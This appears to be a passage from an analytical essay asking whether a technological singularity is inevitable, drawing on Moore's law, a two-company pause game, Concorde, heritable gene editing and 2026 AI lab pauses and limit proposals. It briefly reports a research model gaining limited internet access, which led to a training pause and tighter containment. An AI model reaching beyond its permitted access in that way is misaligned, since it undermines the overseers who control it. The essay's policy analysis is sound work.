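Nordmann noted that the semiconductor industry treated Moore's law, the usual example of an unstoppable trend, as a road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it. The road map mattered because no company could make the next generation of chips alone. Suppliers of lenses, chemicals and machinery had to have their products ready at about the same time. From the 1990s, the industry published shared plans, which gave each supplier reason to believe the others would be ready. The forecast therefore helped bring about the progress it predicted.

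A determinist can reply that the companies had little choice about spending the money. Around 2000, more than twenty companies made the most advanced chips. Twenty years later, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still did. The others had decided that the next factory would cost too much, and chips kept improving without them, which is how selection is supposed to work.

But as companies dropped out, the trend came to depend on the few that remained. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Since 2022, the United States has used such bottlenecks to restrict the advanced chips and equipment that China can buy. Competition kept chips improving, but it also made that improvement easier for a few governments to interrupt.

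Historians of technology often emphasise the role of choice. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) argues that household refrigerators run on electric motors rather than natural gas because of the electric power industry's influence over consumers decades earlier, not because electricity is naturally superior. It concludes that nothing in technological change is historically necessary.

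The refrigerator example is too weak to refute the claim that a singularity is inevitable. It shows that people could have had a different kind of refrigerator, not that they might have done without refrigerators. Someone who expects a singularity can accept that people's choices will decide which company brings it about, how, and under whose rules. A critic needs examples of technologies that people could have had but went without.

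### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

Belief in inevitability can also help make a forecast come true. The article in MIT Technology Review calls this "the law of self-fulfilling prophecy": if everyone thinks a trend is inescapable, it probably will be. People who might have objected to a technology in their schools or workplaces see no point in fighting it. Dotson (2015) describes determinism as antidemocratic for a similar reason, since citizens who think a technology is unavoidable have nothing left to decide.

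Fisher and Severini write that companies and governments have a strong incentive to build artificial general intelligence first if they think it is certain to arrive. If it does become inevitable, they argue, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believe it is.

A simple game shows when this happens. Two companies each decide whether to pause or continue. The table gives the value of each outcome to one company, using illustrative numbers.

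| The company's choice | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Continue, if it cares most about winning | 4 | 1 |
| Continue, if it cares most about keeping AI under control | 2 | 1 |

A company that cares most about winning does better by continuing, no matter what its rival does (a payoff of 4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so its beliefs about the rival make no difference. Vinge assumes this situation in his argument.

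A company that cares most about control prefers a joint pause to any other outcome, but it doesn't want to pause alone. Let q be the chance that its rival will pause. On average, pausing is then worth 3q and continuing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so pausing is better when q is above one half. If both companies think the other will probably continue, that belief is enough to make both continue, although each would have preferred a joint pause. A reliable way for each company to check whether the other has paused could end the race.

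Chalmers heard this reasoning when he discussed the singularity with cadets and staff at West Point. Somebody asked whether the American government might prevent human-level AI from being built because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Nobody in his account considered an agreement with that power.

Belief can't make up for a missing idea. Many people in the twentieth century were certain that machines would soon think, but their certainty did not produce the algorithms. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts if people treat it as a warning. When Altman called the coming future "unstoppable" in 2021, he gave competitors a reason to race. His November 2026 proposal to limit superintelligence makes sense only if someone can stop its development.

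### Supersonic passenger flight

Concorde, a British and French airliner, entered service in 1976 and carried about a hundred passengers across the Atlantic in three and a half hours, at twice the speed of sound. Air France and British Airways retired it in 2003, and passengers have since crossed the ocean at less than half that speed. Anyone who had extended the trend in aircraft speeds from 1920 to 1970 would have expected much faster flights.

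Cost was a major reason. Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and oil prices rose sharply in 1973, before it entered commercial service. Airlines that had taken options on the aircraft gave them up, and only the British and French national airlines bought it. The US Congress had already stopped funding a rival Boeing aircraft in 1971.

The law added to the cost. An aircraft flying faster than sound makes a loud boom along its whole path, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land. That ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles. With fewer routes, a manufacturer can sell fewer aircraft and has to recover more of its development costs from each one. A development cost of $10 billion, for example, adds $20 million to the price of each aircraft if the manufacturer sells 500, but $100 million if it sells 100.

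Without public objections to the noise of supersonic jets, Congress and the aviation authorities would have had much less reason to bring in the law. In 1964 the American government flew these jets over Oklahoma City for six months to see how people would react. By the end, about a quarter of the residents said they could not learn to live with the noise.

We can partly separate these causes by comparing routes. Supersonic flight over the ocean remained legal, but no airline replaced Concorde there after 2003. The ban can't have stopped those flights directly, so cost better explains their absence. Over land, the ban would have stopped even a profitable aircraft. Repealing the American ban may soon provide a further test. In June 2025, President Trump ordered the aviation authorities to repeal it, and Boom Supersonic, which flew a small test aircraft faster than sound that year, hopes to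 build a new airliner. If supersonic flights over land return once they are legal, the law mattered more than the ocean routes suggest.

Air forces kept supersonic aircraft after airlines gave up Concorde. The selection theory predicts this difference, because a country whose fighters are slower than the enemy's may lose a war, while airlines had much less to lose by giving up Concorde. Concorde's retirement therefore refutes the idea that people always use whatever they can build, but not Vinge's narrower claim about technologies that give their owners a decisive advantage. Advanced AI looks more like the fighter than Concorde because it could give its owners such an advantage.

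### Heritable human gene editing

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. The girls could pass the changes on to their own children. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, including more than a hundred in China within days, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. In the seven years after his announcement, the only other such birth publicly reported was that of a third child from the same project.

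Demand for embryo editing is weak because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have a clinic test their embryos and choose one without the disease. Editing is also unsafe so far, because it can change the wrong gene or miss some of an embryo's cells. Money was not the main obstacle, since laboratories can buy the editing tools cheaply and thousands of fertility clinics know how to handle embryos.

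National laws on heritable genome editing are unusually uniform. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions. No country explicitly allowed it. Since 2015, the US Congress has prevented the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials.

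How much the law achieves beyond scientists' own norms is harder to judge. Researchers also held back in several countries where no specific law applied, which suggests that norms and doubts about safety account for much of the restraint. But norms alone did not stop He Jiankui, who knew that most of his colleagues would object and went ahead anyway. His prison sentence probably made others less willing to try.

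This record is only partly encouraging for anyone hoping to prevent a singularity. Governments and scientists kept a cheap and feasible technology from spreading, but they did not prevent its first use. A similar failure with AI could be more serious, because a single intelligence explosion might set off a process that nobody could stop, which the birth of three edited children did not. But frontier AI development is far harder to hide, because it needs data centres that use as much electricity as a city, while He Jiankui needed only a small team.

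Competition was also weak, because a country that edited its citizens' embryos would wait twenty years or more for any advantage, while a better AI model can bring in revenue within weeks. The restraint may not last. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe.

### Pauses and withdrawals in 2026

Direct evidence about AI itself came in 2026, when OpenAI twice paused some of its work. On 18 August it announced that it was pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). The second pause was broader. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

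Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). OpenAI resumed training without live internet access, and it now has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

The American government also forced a halt. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. This showed that a government can take a large company's leading models off the market at short notice. But withdrawing a model does not stop the company from developing the next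 one, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled by October does not suggest a lasting slowdown.

Rivals kept developing AI in the meantime. Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. OpenAI released its next flagship about six weeks after its pause ended. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

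Such contracts make stopping more expensive but not impossible. A company may owe the money even if it no longer wants the computers, but companies renegotiate contracts, some go bankrupt, and investors who lose confidence can stop paying long before anyone has spent $895 billion.

### The proposal for limits

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that leading AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and pass each successive threshold only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The limits would also apply to well-behaved systems, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman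 and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

Of the companies building AI, the one that cares most about control prefers this, if it is sincere. But the same essay praises competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, and calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Downes (2026) calls the proposal "a fancy" way of saying that there are no limits.

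Whether Downes is right depends on who decides when a limit may move. A company that judges its own safeguards can loosen the limit whenever it becomes inconvenient, while an outside judge applying the same rule could hold the company back for years. According to The Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's two essays on the subject provides for outside checks.

The companies would also need a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text, before the model receives any later training. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, measured on its own unpublished code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical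 problems when it reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with his company's figures. He pointed out that each company tests its models on different code, so a loss of 0.76 at one may not mean the same as 0.76 at another. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model learns later. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. At the recent pace of Anthropic's models, gaining 15.5 points takes about six months.

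Kaplan worries mainly that a limit on perplexity would restrict only the first stage of training. Companies would then shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies. This is a serious objection to using perplexity as the only measure, but the two rivals disagree about how to limit AI, and both have discussed limiting it in public. Pachocki told an interviewer a few days later that "we must establish a stopping point". As of early December 2026, the companies had not agreed on one.

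### Whether a pause is control or only delay

The pauses refute one extreme form of determinism, in which training continues by itself even when people decide to stop it. OpenAI stopped even though doing so was to its disadvantage. But Vinge never denied that a developer could pause for two weeks; he claimed that others would continue, and they did.

How long a pause delays a singularity depends on which companies take part. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses alone for a year. The rival catches up after three months and carries on, so the most advanced AI is delayed by only three months. If both pause for a year, the delay is a year. A company acting alone can therefore delay the frontier by no more than its lead. OpenAI's eleven-day pause was probably too short to have much effect on the date of a singularity.

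A short pause can still affect how a technology develops. OpenAI resumed training with tighter containment, which is the kind of influence Vinge allowed for when he wrote that humans set the initial conditions. A pause would show that people can also decide whether a singularity happens only if developers knew how to go further, expected to profit from it, and still held back together until they had met some condition, even if that took years. Nothing in 2026 came close to this, so the year is weak evidence either way about whether a determined joint effort would work.

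### Unwillingness as an obstacle

Chalmers and Hutter both considered unwillingness the most likely obstacle to a singularity. Chalmers reasoned that people who are able to do something will do it if they want to enough and circumstances allow, so a possible singularity can fail to happen only through bad luck or because people decide against it. He added that intelligent machines might decline to build successors, because people had designed them that way or because they saw that a successor would not serve their interests.

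Neither Chalmers nor Hutter thought that disinclination was likely to prevent a singularity. Chalmers found it far from obvious that anything would prevent one, and doubted that a ban could last indefinitely. Hutter called disinclination the "most (but not very) likely" obstacle. He compared stopping AI research with the slow negotiations over climate change, and thought that resisting technology and market forces would be "very difficult (but not impossible)".

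Both therefore narrowly reject inevitability. Their view also rests on general reasoning from 2010 and 2012, when there were no large AI companies to observe. The pauses and the proposal for limits suggest that some developers are more willing to hold back than competition alone would lead one to expect, though the spending suggests that they are still not very willing.

### Inevitable, likely by default and hard to prevent

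Writers often conflate three claims about a singularity. The first is that it is inevitable, meaning it will come whatever people do. The second is that it is likely by default, meaning it will probably come if people carry on as they are. The third is that it is hard to prevent, meaning that even people who wanted to stop it would probably fail, or would never manage to organise the attempt.

We can't tell from a forecaster's overall probability which of these they believe. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that governments and companies will make a serious joint effort to prevent a singularity. The three forecasters in the table then all give a singularity the same overall probability.

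| Forecaster | Chance if people carry on as now | Chance if they make a joint effort to stop it | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| C | 87.5% | 0% | 70% |

A thinks trying to stop the singularity would be useless, while C thinks it would certainly work but that people probably won't try. A would advise a government to prepare for the singularity, and C would advise it to negotiate a treaty. Someone who considers the singularity inevitable would have to put 100 per cent in every column.

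Competition and continued spending raise the chance that a singularity happens by default, and make it less likely that anyone will organise a joint effort to stop it. If Bostrom is right about falling costs, such an effort is less likely to succeed the longer it has to last. Concorde and gene editing are only weak evidence against 100 per cent in the third column, because the rewards for breaking ranks were small in both cases. Nobody has observed a joint effort to stop a technology as profitable as AI, so the figures in that column rest mostly on judgement.

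Hutter thought that a singularity might already be unavoidable in practice. He compared society to a spaceship close to a black hole's event horizon, which could in principle still escape but is doomed because its engines are too weak. By this comparison, a singularity would be very hard to prevent but not inevitable. Unlike the ship's crew, who cannot build stronger engines, governments and companies can still improve their ability to prevent a singularity by agreeing on limits and on ways to check that everyone keeps to them.
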